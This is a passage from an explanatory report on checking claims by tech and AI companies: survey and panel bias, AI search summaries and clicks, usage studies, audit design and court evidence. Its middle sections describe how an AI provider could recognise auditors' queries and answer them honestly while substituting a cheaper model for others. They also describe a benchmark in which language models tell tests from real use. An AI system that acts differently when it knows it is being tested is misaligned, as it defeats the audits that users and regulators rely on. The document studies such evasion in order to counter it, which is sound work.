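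Shi and colleagues' data suggest how much a desktop panel misses. ChatGPT reached 4.6% of active households in October 2024 and peaked at nearly 7.9% in the following months. Google reached only about 49%, although surely far more than half of American households that go online use it. ChatGPT's true reach was therefore probably much higher than 7.9%. The trend is more reliable than the level if the share of people using ChatGPT on their phones didn't change much.

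### Sampling error and panel bias

Suppose that 2% of a panel of 10,000 adults used a product last month. The usual 95% margin of error is:

```
1.96 * sqrt(0.02 * 0.98 / 10,000) = 0.0027, or 0.27 percentage points
```

In a population of 260 million adults, that gives 5.2 million users, plus or minus 0.7 million. If researchers drew many random panels and calculated this range for each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true number.

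The margin covers only the luck of the draw. It assumes that users of the product are as likely to join the panel as everyone else. People who agree to install tracking software may care less about privacy or have more free time, and either trait could be related to using a chatbot:

| How likely users are to join, compared with others | True number if the panel shows 2% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 10.2 million |
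| Equally likely | 5.2 million |
| Twice as likely | 2.6 million |

The first and last numbers are far outside the range of 4.5 to 5.9 million. Recruiting 100,000 people the same way would shrink the margin to about 0.2 million but leave the estimate just as wrong. Research firms correct for known differences by giving more weight to groups underrepresented in the panel, such as older people. This works only if age, or whatever else they adjust for, accounts for the difference.

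A good survey could check Meta's claim that Muse has 10 million accounts. The US and Canada have roughly 300 million adults, so 10 million people would be about 3.3% of them. A random survey of 10,000 adults should find about 333 who had set up Muse, give or take 35. If it found only 100, people might have forgotten setting it up, Meta might have counted many duplicate accounts, or the claim might be wrong. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people would have a margin of error of about 3.3 million, which is too wide to distinguish 10 million from 7 million. The claim that a quarter of adopters use Muse daily would be harder to test, since even the larger survey would include only about 333 adopters.

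### Do AI summaries reduce clicks to websites?

In 2024 Google began to show AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries, at the top of many search pages. Online publishers blamed them for falling traffic. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) examined the effect using a browsing panel run by the research firm Ipsos:

1. The panel's software recorded every web address that 900 US adults visited on a tracked device in March 2025. The records included 68,879 different Google searches.
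2. In April, a scraping service ran the same searches again so that the researchers could see which ones produced a summary. About 18% did.
3. The researchers looked at each person's next page visit to see whether it matched a link on the results page.

| What people did next | Pages with a summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | None to click |
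| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Two weeks after Pew published these figures, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that total clicks from unpaid results had been "relatively stable year-over-year". She also reported slightly more "quality clicks", meaning clicks after which the user doesn't quickly go back. Without naming Pew, she objected that third-party reports of dramatic declines often relied on flawed methods, isolated examples, or changes that predated the AI features.

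Reid gave no totals and didn't define "relatively stable" or how quickly a user has to go back for a click not to count. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* made much the same criticism, and added that many sites were appearing in more searches but getting fewer clicks. Data from individual sites can't confirm or refute Reid's claim, because Reid acknowledged that some sites were losing traffic while others, such as forums, were gaining it.

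Both sides could be right, since Pew measured clicks per search page and Reid described the total. Suppose that the summaries caused the whole difference Pew found. People would then click something on about 9% of the pages with summaries instead of 15%:

```
average click rate = 0.82 * 15% + 0.18 * 9% = 13.9%
```

That is 7% fewer clicks per search than there would be without summaries. If people also searched 8% more often, total clicks would stay the same, and Reid did say that people were searching more. But if Google showed summaries on half of all searches and nothing else changed, clicks per search would fall by 20%, and searches would have to rise by 25% to make up for it.

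Pew's data covered one month, so they couldn't show a change over a year. The method also introduced some errors. Google might have shown a summary in March but not in April, or the reverse. If these mismatches were random, they would have made the difference look smaller than it was. Pew also counted a click on a result that had disappeared by April as leaving Google for another site.

A more serious objection is that Google doesn't choose at random which searches get a summary. In Pew's data, 60% of searches that began with a question word got one, and people who ask a quick factual question may be less likely to click anyway. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same browsing records with a statistical model that adjusted for a search's length and wording and for each person's general tendency to click.

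The difference remained, but its size depended on the search. In the model, the odds of a click were about half as high with a summary for very short searches, but only about 30% lower for a ten-word search with a noun and a verb, which is much more likely to produce a summary. The simple comparison of 8% with 15% may therefore overstate the effect on the searches where summaries are most common. Chapekis and colleagues, all from Pew, make no causal claim, and their paper isn't independent confirmation because it uses the same panel and month.

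Other researchers have tried to measure cause and effect. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) found that AI Overviews reduced traffic to Wikipedia, which is a useful test case because it publishes its page views and gets much of its traffic from search engines. The paper also cites a two-week field experiment with 1,000 users, by Agarwal and Sen, in which summaries substantially reduced clicks on ordinary results. An experiment is better evidence than a browsing panel here because researchers can compare similar users who do and don't see summaries.

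Summaries therefore probably reduce clicks per search. Google's claim about the total remains hard to test because an outsider would need to follow a representative panel for at least a year, on phones as well as computers. Google could settle the question much faster by publishing its counts.

### Visitors sent back by chatbots

Websites can also lose visitors when people ask a chatbot instead of a search engine. Shi and colleagues grouped the Comscore records into ChatGPT sessions and Google queries, then checked whether each led to a visit to an outside website. They found at least one visit after 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. Over ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to an outside website, compared with 9.6% for Google.

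The two percentages measure different activities. A ChatGPT session can contain many questions, and people often use ChatGPT to write or calculate, which doesn't involve a website. The researchers had no access to prompts. If ChatGPT searched the web in only 30% of sessions, and all the visits came from those, the rate for those sessions would be 18%. The count also left out visits without a referrer.

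It is less clear whether ChatGPT replaces ordinary searches. Households' searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly when they began using ChatGPT, but 20 to 30 weeks later they had fallen by about 39% of the earlier average. But households choose when to start, and something else in their lives may have changed at the same time. Shi and colleagues therefore also studied February 5, 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. They compared existing users who gained access that day with people who had used Google's Gemini. They found no clear overall change in ordinary searches, though households that had searched less beforehand cut back by about 36%.

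Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking crawlers, approaches the question from the website's side and publishes this ratio for several companies:

```
crawl-to-referral ratio = pages requested by the company's crawlers
                          / page visits that name the company's site as referrer
```

Suppose a company's crawlers request 50,000 pages from a site and its chatbot sends the site 50 visitors, for a measured ratio of 1,000 to 1. If another 50 people came from the chatbot's phone app, which sent no referrer, the real ratio is 500 to 1. If the company then doubles its crawling to train a new model, the measured ratio rises to 2,000 to 1, although the site has lost no visitors.

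The ratio can also make a company look better than it should. In Seiden and colleagues' canary test, Claude's answers used text that Brave's crawler had fetched, and those requests wouldn't count toward Anthropic's ratio. Googlebot gathers pages for both ordinary search and AI features, so Google's ratio can't isolate the effect of AI. Website owners can use the ratio to decide whether to admit a crawler, but a high ratio doesn't contradict a company's statement unless the company promised to send visitors in return.

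### What people use chatbots for

AI developers also publish studies of what people do with their products. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares three of them:

| | Anthropic | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude | Copilot | ChatGPT |
| Conversations | About 1 million | About 200,000 | About 1 million |
| Model that sorted them | Claude | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini |
| Categories | Tasks, grouped into three levels by Anthropic | Work activities | Work activities, reported in broader groups |

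All three started from O*NET, a US government database of occupations and the tasks they involve, but they used different parts of it. A difference between the published results for Claude and ChatGPT could therefore come from different users or different categories. Outsiders can't sort the conversations again to find out which, because the companies keep them private, for good reason.

A topic's share of usage also depends on whether the developer counts messages or users. If one of ten users sends 100 messages about coding and the other nine each send 10 about health, coding accounts for 53% of messages but only 10% of users.

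Outsiders can collect conversations by asking users to donate them. ChatGPT users can export their history, and people covered by European data protection law have a right to a copy. The donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used that right to request files that included their messages, ChatGPT's replies, the times, and the model that answered. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan gave researchers their full exports after a program on their devices had removed names and contact details. They also reported their age and gender, which the researchers could link to whole conversations.

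These donors came from Clickworker, a website where people do small online jobs. The paper acknowledges that they aren't representative of their countries' populations and that this kind of work affects what they use ChatGPT for. A company's study can cover far more users, but readers have to trust how the company sampled and sorted the data.

Willingness to donate chats can also be related to how people use the product. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), users of the companion service Character.AI were more likely to share their chats if they had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves or were single. Those who used the service more intensively or reported higher well-being were less likely to share. The researchers adjusted the results with a Heckman correction, which models each person's chance of donating. The correction relies on assumptions about unmeasured reasons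 for donating.

Outsiders can study API use through gateways. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens that passed through one of them, OpenRouter. OpenRouter's customers are an unusual group, and the data leave out companies that buy directly from developers or run models themselves. The study also inferred customers' locations from billing details, so a company billed in the United States would count as American even if its users lived elsewhere.

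How well outsiders can check a claim about purpose depends on its wording:

| Invented claim | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| "Most of our users in Brazil use it for work" | Test it with a representative survey that defines work |
| "Ten percent of messages are about health" | Estimate it from donated chats, with an unknown bias |
| "Businesses mostly use our API for coding" | See only the part that passes through gateways |
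| "Almost nobody uses it for this harmful purpose" | Find individual cases, but not measure how common they are |

Donated chats are particularly weak evidence for the last claim. If one user in a thousand had such conversations, a random sample of 1,252 people would include about one such user, and that person could delete the conversations before donating or refuse to donate.

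## How the measured party can distort the result

A company that expects outsiders to test it can change the result without changing what its ordinary users get. It can behave well only when watched, leave the questionable conduct to a supplier, change its behaviour after a study comes out, or redefine its claim. The carmaker Volkswagen is the best-documented example of behaving well only when watched, because it eventually admitted how it had deceived its testers.

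### Volkswagen's diesel cars

From late 2008 Volkswagen sold "Clean Diesel" cars in the United States. According to the FTC, its promotional material claimed that the cars cut emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, by 90%. Regulators tested such cars on rollers in a laboratory, using standard patterns of acceleration and braking that anyone could look up. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how Volkswagen's software recognised these patterns and switched the car to a cleaner mode. On the road, the software greatly reduced the emission controls.

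In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California, through cities, on highways and in the hills. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, compared the results with the US standard:

| Car | NOx on the road | NOx in the laboratory |
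|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 15 to 35 times the standard | Below the standard |
| Vehicle B | 5 to 20 times the standard | Below the standard |
| Vehicle C | At or below the standard, but about 10 times on hilly rural roads | Not tested |

Vehicles A and B were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

Repeating the laboratory test would only have produced more passes, because the software recognised and responded to the test's standard pattern, which was absent on the road. High road readings alone might have meant a broken car, but the same two cars had passed in the laboratory and showed no fault codes. Cold engines couldn't explain the difference either, since the engines were already warm in the road tests.

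On a longer trip, Vehicle B met the standard on flat stretches of highway with cruise control on, so a team that had tested it only on those stretches would have found nothing wrong.

The measurements also didn't show why the results differed. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen gave regulators data and explanations that pointed to innocent technical problems. Its engineers admitted the truth to California's regulator on September 3, 2015, according to a timeline by the university's emissions research centre, CAFEE (2019). In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty, pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, and test its cars with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed it.

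### Behaving well only when watched

Cai and colleagues describe how an AI provider could use the advertised model to answer questions that look like a test and a cheaper model to answer everything else. This attack is hypothetical, but Meta has reportedly treated regulators' searches differently in its advertising business.

Meta's Ad Library lets anyone search the ads on Facebook and Instagram. According to internal documents obtained by Reuters (republished by Carrier Management, 2025), Meta learned that Japanese regulators were using it to look for scams. Its staff identified the most common search terms, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Their stated aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". By the end, they were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and a prominent legislator publicly praised the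 decline.

Meta replied that it had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams overall. The first point is a fair defence of the deletions, but the second doesn't follow. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' searches find 500. If the company deletes 450 of those, the regulators will see a 90% drop, although the total has fallen by only 4.5%.

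### How recognised queries dilute an audit

Suppose that a provider substitutes another model's answers for a share `q` of ordinary requests. It recognises a share `r` of an auditor's queries and answers those honestly. If it treats the remaining queries like any others, the auditor sees this share of substituted answers:

```
observed share = q * (1 - r)
```

If `q` is 10% and `r` is 90%, the observed share is 1%, so 200 queries contain about 2 substituted answers instead of 20:

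| Share of audit queries recognised | Substituted answers expected in 200 | Chance that there are none |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | About 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 50% | 10 | About 1 in 28,500 |
| 90% | 2 | About 13% |

Even an auditor who could spot every substituted answer would therefore find none in about one audit in eight. Real tests need more evidence than a single answer. *API-TAIL* needed around eight strange-looking answers out of 200 in one setting. If only substituted answers looked strange, it would reach that number in about one audit in 1,000.

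A clean result also proves less if the provider can recognise the auditor's queries and answer them with the advertised model. If none of 200 answers comes from a substitute model, the rule of thumb `3/n` gives an upper limit of 1.5% for the observed share of substitutes. To get the limit for ordinary customers, the auditor has to divide by `1 - r`, where `r` is the share of its queries that the provider recognises. The limit rises to 15% if the provider recognises 90% of them, and a clean result sets no limit if it recognises them all. The auditor rarely knows `r`. A positive result is more reliable, because this kind of cheating makes substitution look rarer than it is.

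Some audits rule out this problem by assumption. *IMMACULATE* (2026), for instance, assumes that the provider can't tell the auditor from a normal user and that it cheats on at least 10% of queries.

Sending more queries helps if the provider recognises only some of them as tests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin estimated how many queries their random-digit test, IRIS, needs when a gateway sends some requests to a clearly different model. It typically needed about 8 when that share was 40%, 16 at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%. The number doubles each time the share halves, so a fall in the observed share from 10% to 1% would require ten times as many queries. For closely related models, the number quadruples each time the share halves, so the same fall would require a hundred times as many.

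### Suppliers, later changes and new definitions

A company's promise about its own crawlers doesn't cover crawlers run by its suppliers. In the canary token experiment, Claude's answers contained text that Brave's crawler had fetched. Companies can have ordinary business reasons to use a supplier, so using one isn't evidence of evasion. But a tester who watches only the company's declared crawlers will miss the supplier's.

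Conduct can also move to another country. After Taiwan made Meta verify advertisers' identities, Meta's systems showed the blocked ads more often to users elsewhere, according to the documents Reuters obtained. One document noted that the harm would move as well. Someone who measured the ads only in Taiwan would have overestimated the improvement.

Changes a company makes after findings are published are harder to judge. The company may fix the problem, as its critics wanted, but it may also fix only the published examples or make the test harder to repeat. Cai and colleagues report that several major API providers removed or restricted a setting after researchers had used it to reconstruct a model's full token probabilities. This took useful information away from auditors, but the providers also had a security reason, since one of the studies showed how to steal part of a model.

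A company's description of an update may not reveal its purpose. In 2014 Volkswagen changed its software to recognise emissions tests better, partly by using the steering wheel angle, but told regulators that the update would improve durability and emissions. Companies also change systems during studies. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) mention a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.

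A company can change what counts as a breach by redefining its claim. After OpenAI stopped promising that ChatGPT-User would obey robots.txt, requests that ignored the file no longer contradicted its documentation. Meta's staff saw a similar advantage in verifying advertisers voluntarily, because Meta could then "set our own definitions of verification". According to the documents, 55% of Meta's 2024 advertising revenue came from verified sources. A spokesperson later said that 70% came from advertisers that Meta considers verified. Outsiders would need both definitions of "verified" to know whether the higher figure reflects real progress.

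### Countermeasures and their costs

| Countermeasure | What it makes harder for the company | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Queries that resemble ordinary use | Recognising a test by its content | Each answer usually reveals less |
| Many accounts and places | Recognising the tester | Expense; honest regional differences can look like cheating |
| Secret probes, replaced regularly | Preparing for known questions | Others can't check them at first; each new set needs a new baseline |
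| Random timing | Behaving well on a schedule | A slower test, during which the system may change |
| Holding back part of the test | Fixing only the published examples | Fewer examples that others can examine |
| Comparison with volunteers | Treating auditors differently from users | Recruitment, privacy and unrepresentative volunteers |

Writing queries that look ordinary is difficult. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company. A provider could use such a model to look for auditors' queries. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the scores don't show how often a model would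 notice a test unprompted or behave differently because of it.

The study also found that small details of style affect how natural a record looks. All the models rated sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. Replacing the last few messages with another model's didn't remove such differences. An auditor who writes probes with a language model may therefore make them recognisable without realising it.

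In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) test whether a provider has substituted another model by asking harmless questions about facts at the edge of the advertised model's knowledge, where even its wrong answers tend to be consistent. The auditor can keep generating new questions. In simulations, the test caught 95% of cases in which another model answered 15% of requests. If the provider recognised half of the test questions and answered them with the advertised model, the test would be as likely to catch it only if another model answered 30% of ordinary requests. Once the auditor has collected reference answers, an audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

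*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that a company can manipulate an audit more easily if it gets all the auditor's queries before it has to answer any. Sending them in stages removes that advantage and lets the auditor base later queries on earlier answers.

Godinot and colleagues calculated how much an auditor gains by hiding which answers count. They consider a system that makes yes-or-no decisions and a regulator that checks whether it approves two groups at similar rates. With 200 people from each group, a company whose gap is one percentage point over the limit can pass by changing just two answers. The regulator can include some check queries whose true answers it already knows:

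```
chance of catching the company = 1 - (1 - u * m/n)^k
```

Here `m` is the number of changed answers out of `n`, `k` is the number of check queries, and `u` is the chance that the company doesn't recognise a given check query. With two changes, five check queries and `u` at 80%, the chance is only 2%.

The researchers propose making the company answer 2,000 queries while a cryptographic method hides which 400 the regulator has picked. By their formula, changing 220 of the 2,000 answers would give the company at least a 95% chance of passing, and the regulator's chance of catching it would rise to 37%. The formula gives a sufficient number of changes, but fewer might also work, so the true chance of catching the company is probably lower. In their calculations for three real datasets, hiding the selection often about doubled the chance of detection. The company has to cooperate, so this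 is a tool for regulators rather than outsiders.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows that an auditor who can only query an interface the company controls can't detect manipulation that keeps the answers within the legal limit. The paper proposes checking some answers against an independent source, such as what ordinary users see. Comparing two sources in this way is closer to what exposed Volkswagen.

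The two sources don't have to match perfectly. In the experiment, the method for matching them was right 94.2% of the time, so 127 comparisons with an honest company should produce about 7 mismatches. If the company had altered a tenth of its answers, there would be about 19. The reported chance of detecting manipulation was 70%, using 127 comparisons out of 750 queries. The auditor has to measure the matching error independently, because a company that supplied the figure could exaggerate it to hide its changes.

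Volunteers can provide the second source of queries for a chatbot or API. Suppose that 20 of 200 answers to volunteers look substituted, but only 2 of 200 do when an auditor sends the same kinds of questions. Chance can't easily explain that difference (z is about 3.9). If the provider recognised none of the volunteers, the auditor can estimate the share of its own queries that were recognised as 1 − 1%/10%, or 90%. Different account settings could also produce a gap, so the auditor should first swap some questions and accounts between the two groups.

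Testers can keep part of a test secret to check whether a company's later fixes work beyond the published examples. Suppose a tester publishes 100 prompts, keeps 100 similar ones secret, and finds 40 failures in each set. If a later check finds 5 failures among the published prompts and 38 among the secret ones, the company has probably fixed the examples rather than the underlying problem.

### Distortion by the measurer

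Organizations that do the measuring have interests too. Cloudflare and TollBit, for example, sell tools for controlling bots. That is a reason to ask for their data, but not to reject their findings. A result is more convincing when it disappoints the people who paid for it, as the West Virginia study did. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), which commissioned the study, had wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could achieve low NOx emissions, according to CAFEE's timeline.

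The choice of company can mislead even if every measurement is correct. The team tested Volkswagens because the ICCT had asked for cars with particular types of emission control, not because the company was under suspicion (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The award was only about $69,000, and Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested. According to the ICCT, later investigations revealed "widespread misconduct across the industry". Testing a single AI developer may likewise make it look unusually bad, or its untested rivals look good. Running the same test on several companies, as Reuters did with Grok and its competitors, reduces this risk.

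Unpublished null results, meaning tests that found no breach, can make an honest company look dishonest. Suppose 20 teams independently test an honest company, each with a false positive rate of 5%. The chance that at least one reports a breach is 64%. If the teams that find no breach don't publish, readers will see only false alarms.

Pre-registration makes such selection visible. Before collecting data, the tester files a dated plan that names the companies, the claim, the number of queries, the alarm threshold and the stopping rule. Readers can see whether the tester later changed the threshold or left a company out. A public plan could warn the companies, so the tester can keep it sealed with a third party until the test is over. IRIS does part of this by fixing its thresholds and number of queries before it contacts the suspect API, but that alone doesn't oblige anyone to publish a result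 that finds no problem.

When testers share their raw data, others can look for mistakes in the analysis, as Cooper did with the published figures and code of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. But logs and donated chats can identify people, and a company can more easily recognise probes that have been published. The tester can remove personal details and release probes only after replacing them with new ones. Readers can't tell from the raw data whether the tester ran other tests and left them out, unless a registered plan lists them.

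## What the evidence proves to scientists, regulators and courts

A registered plan and published data can convince other researchers that a test was sound. To prove that a company made a false claim, an accuser also has to connect the result to the company and to its words. For a crawler that fetched a page closed by robots.txt, the chain has up to five links:

| Link | What the accuser has to show | Usual evidence |
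|---|---|---|
| The event happened | A program fetched the closed page | The site's server log |
| The company caused it | The company, or someone working for it, sent the program | Published addresses, signatures or planted tokens; otherwise internal records |
| The statement covered it | The promise in force that day applied to this program and this page | A dated copy of the promise |
| It was more than an isolated error | The program did it repeatedly | Tests repeated over time and on several sites |
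| The company knew, where the law asks | Staff were aware that the promise was false | Emails, internal reports, earlier complaints |

Measurement usually supplies the first and fourth links, and a dated copy of the company's documentation often settles the third. The second link is most often missing. Even if each of the first four links is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is only 66%.

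Outsiders can rarely observe what a company's staff knew, but they can write to the company and see whether the conduct continues. Reddit sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter in May 2024. Reddit's complaint alleges that Perplexity replied that it would respect Reddit's robots.txt, but that Perplexity's search answers then cited Reddit forty times as often. The letter is good evidence that Perplexity knew of Reddit's objection from then on. The rise in citations is weaker evidence of scraping, because an outside observer who noticed it guessed that Perplexity had signed a licensing deal with Reddit.

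### How a rival explanation changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on the odds that a company broke its promise:

```
odds after = odds before * (chance of the evidence if there was a breach
                            / chance of the evidence if there wasn't)
```

Suppose a researcher initially thinks a breach is 20% likely, which is odds of 1 to 4. A planted token then appears in a chatbot's answer during a test, a result that is 20 times more likely if there was a breach than if there wasn't (say, 95% against 4.75%). The odds of a breach rise to 20 to 4, or 5 to 1, which is a probability of 83%.

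The researcher then learns that the chatbot's developer may get text from a search company that had permission to fetch the page. If such a company could produce the same evidence 30% of the time, the ratio falls from 20 to about 3.2 (95% divided by 30%). The odds of a breach are then 3.2 to 4, so the probability drops to about 44%.

Repeating the test won't help much. If the search company supplied the first token, it will probably supply the next one too, so ten positive results would distinguish between the two explanations little better than one. The researcher needs a test whose likely result differs between the explanations, such as placing a token on a page that the search company can't reach. If that token appeared in an answer, and this were ten times as likely with a breach as without one, the probability of a breach would rise from 44% to 89%.

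As with bot detectors, the result is also less conclusive when breaches are rare. If the researcher had expected one company in a hundred to be in breach, the original result would have raised the probability of a breach to just 17%.

Scientists can report a 44% probability that a claim is true and leave the question open. A US civil court must decide, normally by asking whether the claim is more likely true than not, so 83% would be enough but 44% wouldn't, although judges and juries seldom put numbers on their beliefs. Regulators can reasonably open an investigation on much weaker evidence, because they can then demand the records that would settle the question.

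### Deception under the FTC Act

In the United States, the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, so most cases don't need the fifth link. A company's knowledge can still affect whether it has to pay.

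The FTC's test is how a reasonable person would understand the whole message, so an exception on another page doesn't necessarily keep a promise from being misleading. OpenAI told advertisers that its crawlers respect robots.txt, while its page about crawlers exempts ChatGPT-User. An advertiser who read only the first page could easily have been misled. The FTC would also have to show that the difference mattered to advertisers, which is less obvious, since many of them want ChatGPT to read their pages.

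The FTC's case over Google's promise to Safari users ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on whether that promise was deceptive. Settlements are common in this field. They show what a regulator alleged and what a company agreed to pay, but they seldom involve testing the measurements behind the allegations.

### Two cases built on regulators' own web tests

On March 16, 2020, investigators from the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, visited google.fr and recorded that Google placed advertising cookies on their computer before they clicked anything. When they used Google's control to turn off personalised ads, one advertising cookie stayed. The CNIL fined Google €100 million that December, and France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in January 2022.

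The investigators' test supplied almost all the evidence the CNIL needed. The cookies came from Google's own site, so it was hard to dispute who had set them. French law also required consent regardless of what Google had promised, so the CNIL didn't have to prove that Google had made a false statement.

Sephora, the cosmetics retailer, told customers that it didn't sell their personal information. The California attorney general's office tested its website with Global Privacy Control switched on and found that data still went to advertising and analytics companies. Under California law, passing data to another company isn't a sale if a suitable contract limits what the recipient may do with it, so the test alone couldn't prove that Sephora's statement was false. The attorney general also alleged that Sephora lacked the necessary contracts, and in August 2022 Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million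 to settle.

An AI developer that sends prompts to an analytics company could be in the same position. A recording made on a user's laptop would justify asking for the developer's contract with that company, but wouldn't show its terms.

### Getting a measurement into court

A lawsuit in US federal court has to pass several tests, the easiest of which comes first. To survive a motion to dismiss, as Strike 3 did against Meta, a plaintiff needs only to allege facts that, if true, would make the claim plausible. The two sides then usually move to discovery, in which each can demand the other's documents. At trial, the plaintiff has to prove the claim with evidence the court admits.

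To get a server log admitted, the site's owner must first authenticate it by giving the court enough evidence to find that it is what the owner claims. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an employee can do this by explaining how the server produces the log and why the result is accurate. Since 2017, Rule 902 has also let a qualified person certify this in writing, so the employee may not have to testify in court. A certificate for a copy of the log typically relies on a content hash.

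A matching hash proves that a copy of the log is identical to the file that was hashed, but not that the site's owner left the log unaltered before then. A careful tester would therefore hash each day's log as it is written and deposit the hashes with a third party. A digital signature from the crawler that covers the page's path would be stronger evidence, because the site's owner can't forge it.

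An expert who interprets the log has to satisfy Rule 702. The side that calls the expert must show that each of these is more likely than not:

1. The expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

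An amendment in December 2023 spelled out that burden of proof and tightened the fourth requirement, partly because some experts had drawn stronger conclusions than their methods supported. Judges also commonly ask whether a method can be tested, whether other specialists have reviewed it, and whether it has a known error rate.

By those standards, the ranking test for random strings is promising, because the publisher can calculate its false positive rate in advance. The study of O'Reilly's books would be easier to attack, since only five of the books came out after the model's training cutoff. In court, opponents would question the unpublished signals behind Cloudflare's figure of 3 to 6 million disguised Perplexity requests a day. Cloudflare could respond by disclosing its method to the court and the other side, possibly under a confidentiality order.

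The fourth requirement also limits what an expert can conclude from a sound test. For example, an LLMmap match with a small open model wouldn't justify testimony that the reseller had run that model.

### What survived in Reddit v. SerpApi

On July 31, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan applied the plausibility test to Reddit's lawsuit over scraped search results, in which Reddit had used a marked test post to trace its text to Perplexity. Most of the case rests on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. The technology here is SearchGuard, with which Google tries to keep automated programs out of its search results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* gives the outcome for each claim:

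| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Circumventing an access control (SerpApi and Perplexity) | Goes ahead |
| Supplying tools for circumventing access controls (SerpApi) | Goes ahead |
| Supplying tools for defeating copy protection (SerpApi) | Dismissed |
| Civil conspiracy | Goes ahead |
| Unjust enrichment and unfair competition | Dismissed |

SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard can't control access to text that anyone can read on Google. Engelmayer disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents. He also found it plausible that some extracts were creative enough for copyright protection, since they ran to several sentences. The copy-protection claim failed because SearchGuard restricts who can reach the text but not what they do with it.

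Reddit's users generally keep the copyright in their posts, but Engelmayer didn't require Reddit to own all the content it was suing over. The DMCA lets any injured person sue, and Reddit had plausibly alleged that it lost licensing income. He also accepted that scraping could undermine Reddit's promise that users can delete their posts, which matters to people who discuss subjects like addiction or fertility.

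The ruling doesn't establish that Perplexity or the scraping companies broke the law, as Search Engine World's *Reddit’s DMCA Case Against Scrapers Survives, Despite Google’s Earlier Loss* notes. Reddit still has to prove that SerpApi bypassed SearchGuard, that this gave access to protected text, and that Perplexity took part.

The test post is weakest on the last point. In its original complaint, Reddit concluded that Perplexity "and/or its Co-Defendants" must have scraped Google's results. The "and/or" matters a great deal to Perplexity, which argued in January that buying scraped data isn't circumvention and that a long "daisy chain" of steps separated it from the alleged misconduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). Engelmayer let the claim proceed because Reddit alleged that Perplexity had set the search parameters and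 run the queries itself, using SerpApi's tool. The test post would have produced the same result if SerpApi had run the searches and sold the text. SerpApi's customer records could show which happened.

According to PPC Land's *SerpApi pushes to kill Reddit's DMCA suit over Google scraping* (2026), Reddit subpoenaed Google for the counts of results pages it uses as evidence of the scale of the scraping, so this evidence didn't come from outside measurement either.

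The surviving claims also don't depend on whether Perplexity's public statements were true. Reddit quotes Perplexity's promise that it "only crawls content in compliance with robots.txt". If Perplexity got the text through Google's results and never crawled Reddit, that promise could be literally true even if Reddit wins. Reddit could also lose on the meaning of "access control" even if Perplexity misled people about where its text came from.

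Since July, Engelmayer has let the circumvention claim against Oxylabs, a Lithuanian company, go ahead because Reddit had alleged enough activity in the United States, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The case is proceeding without AWMProxy, which Reddit has been unable to find. Perplexity has added a free-speech defence under the First Amendment.

### The same technology, a different result

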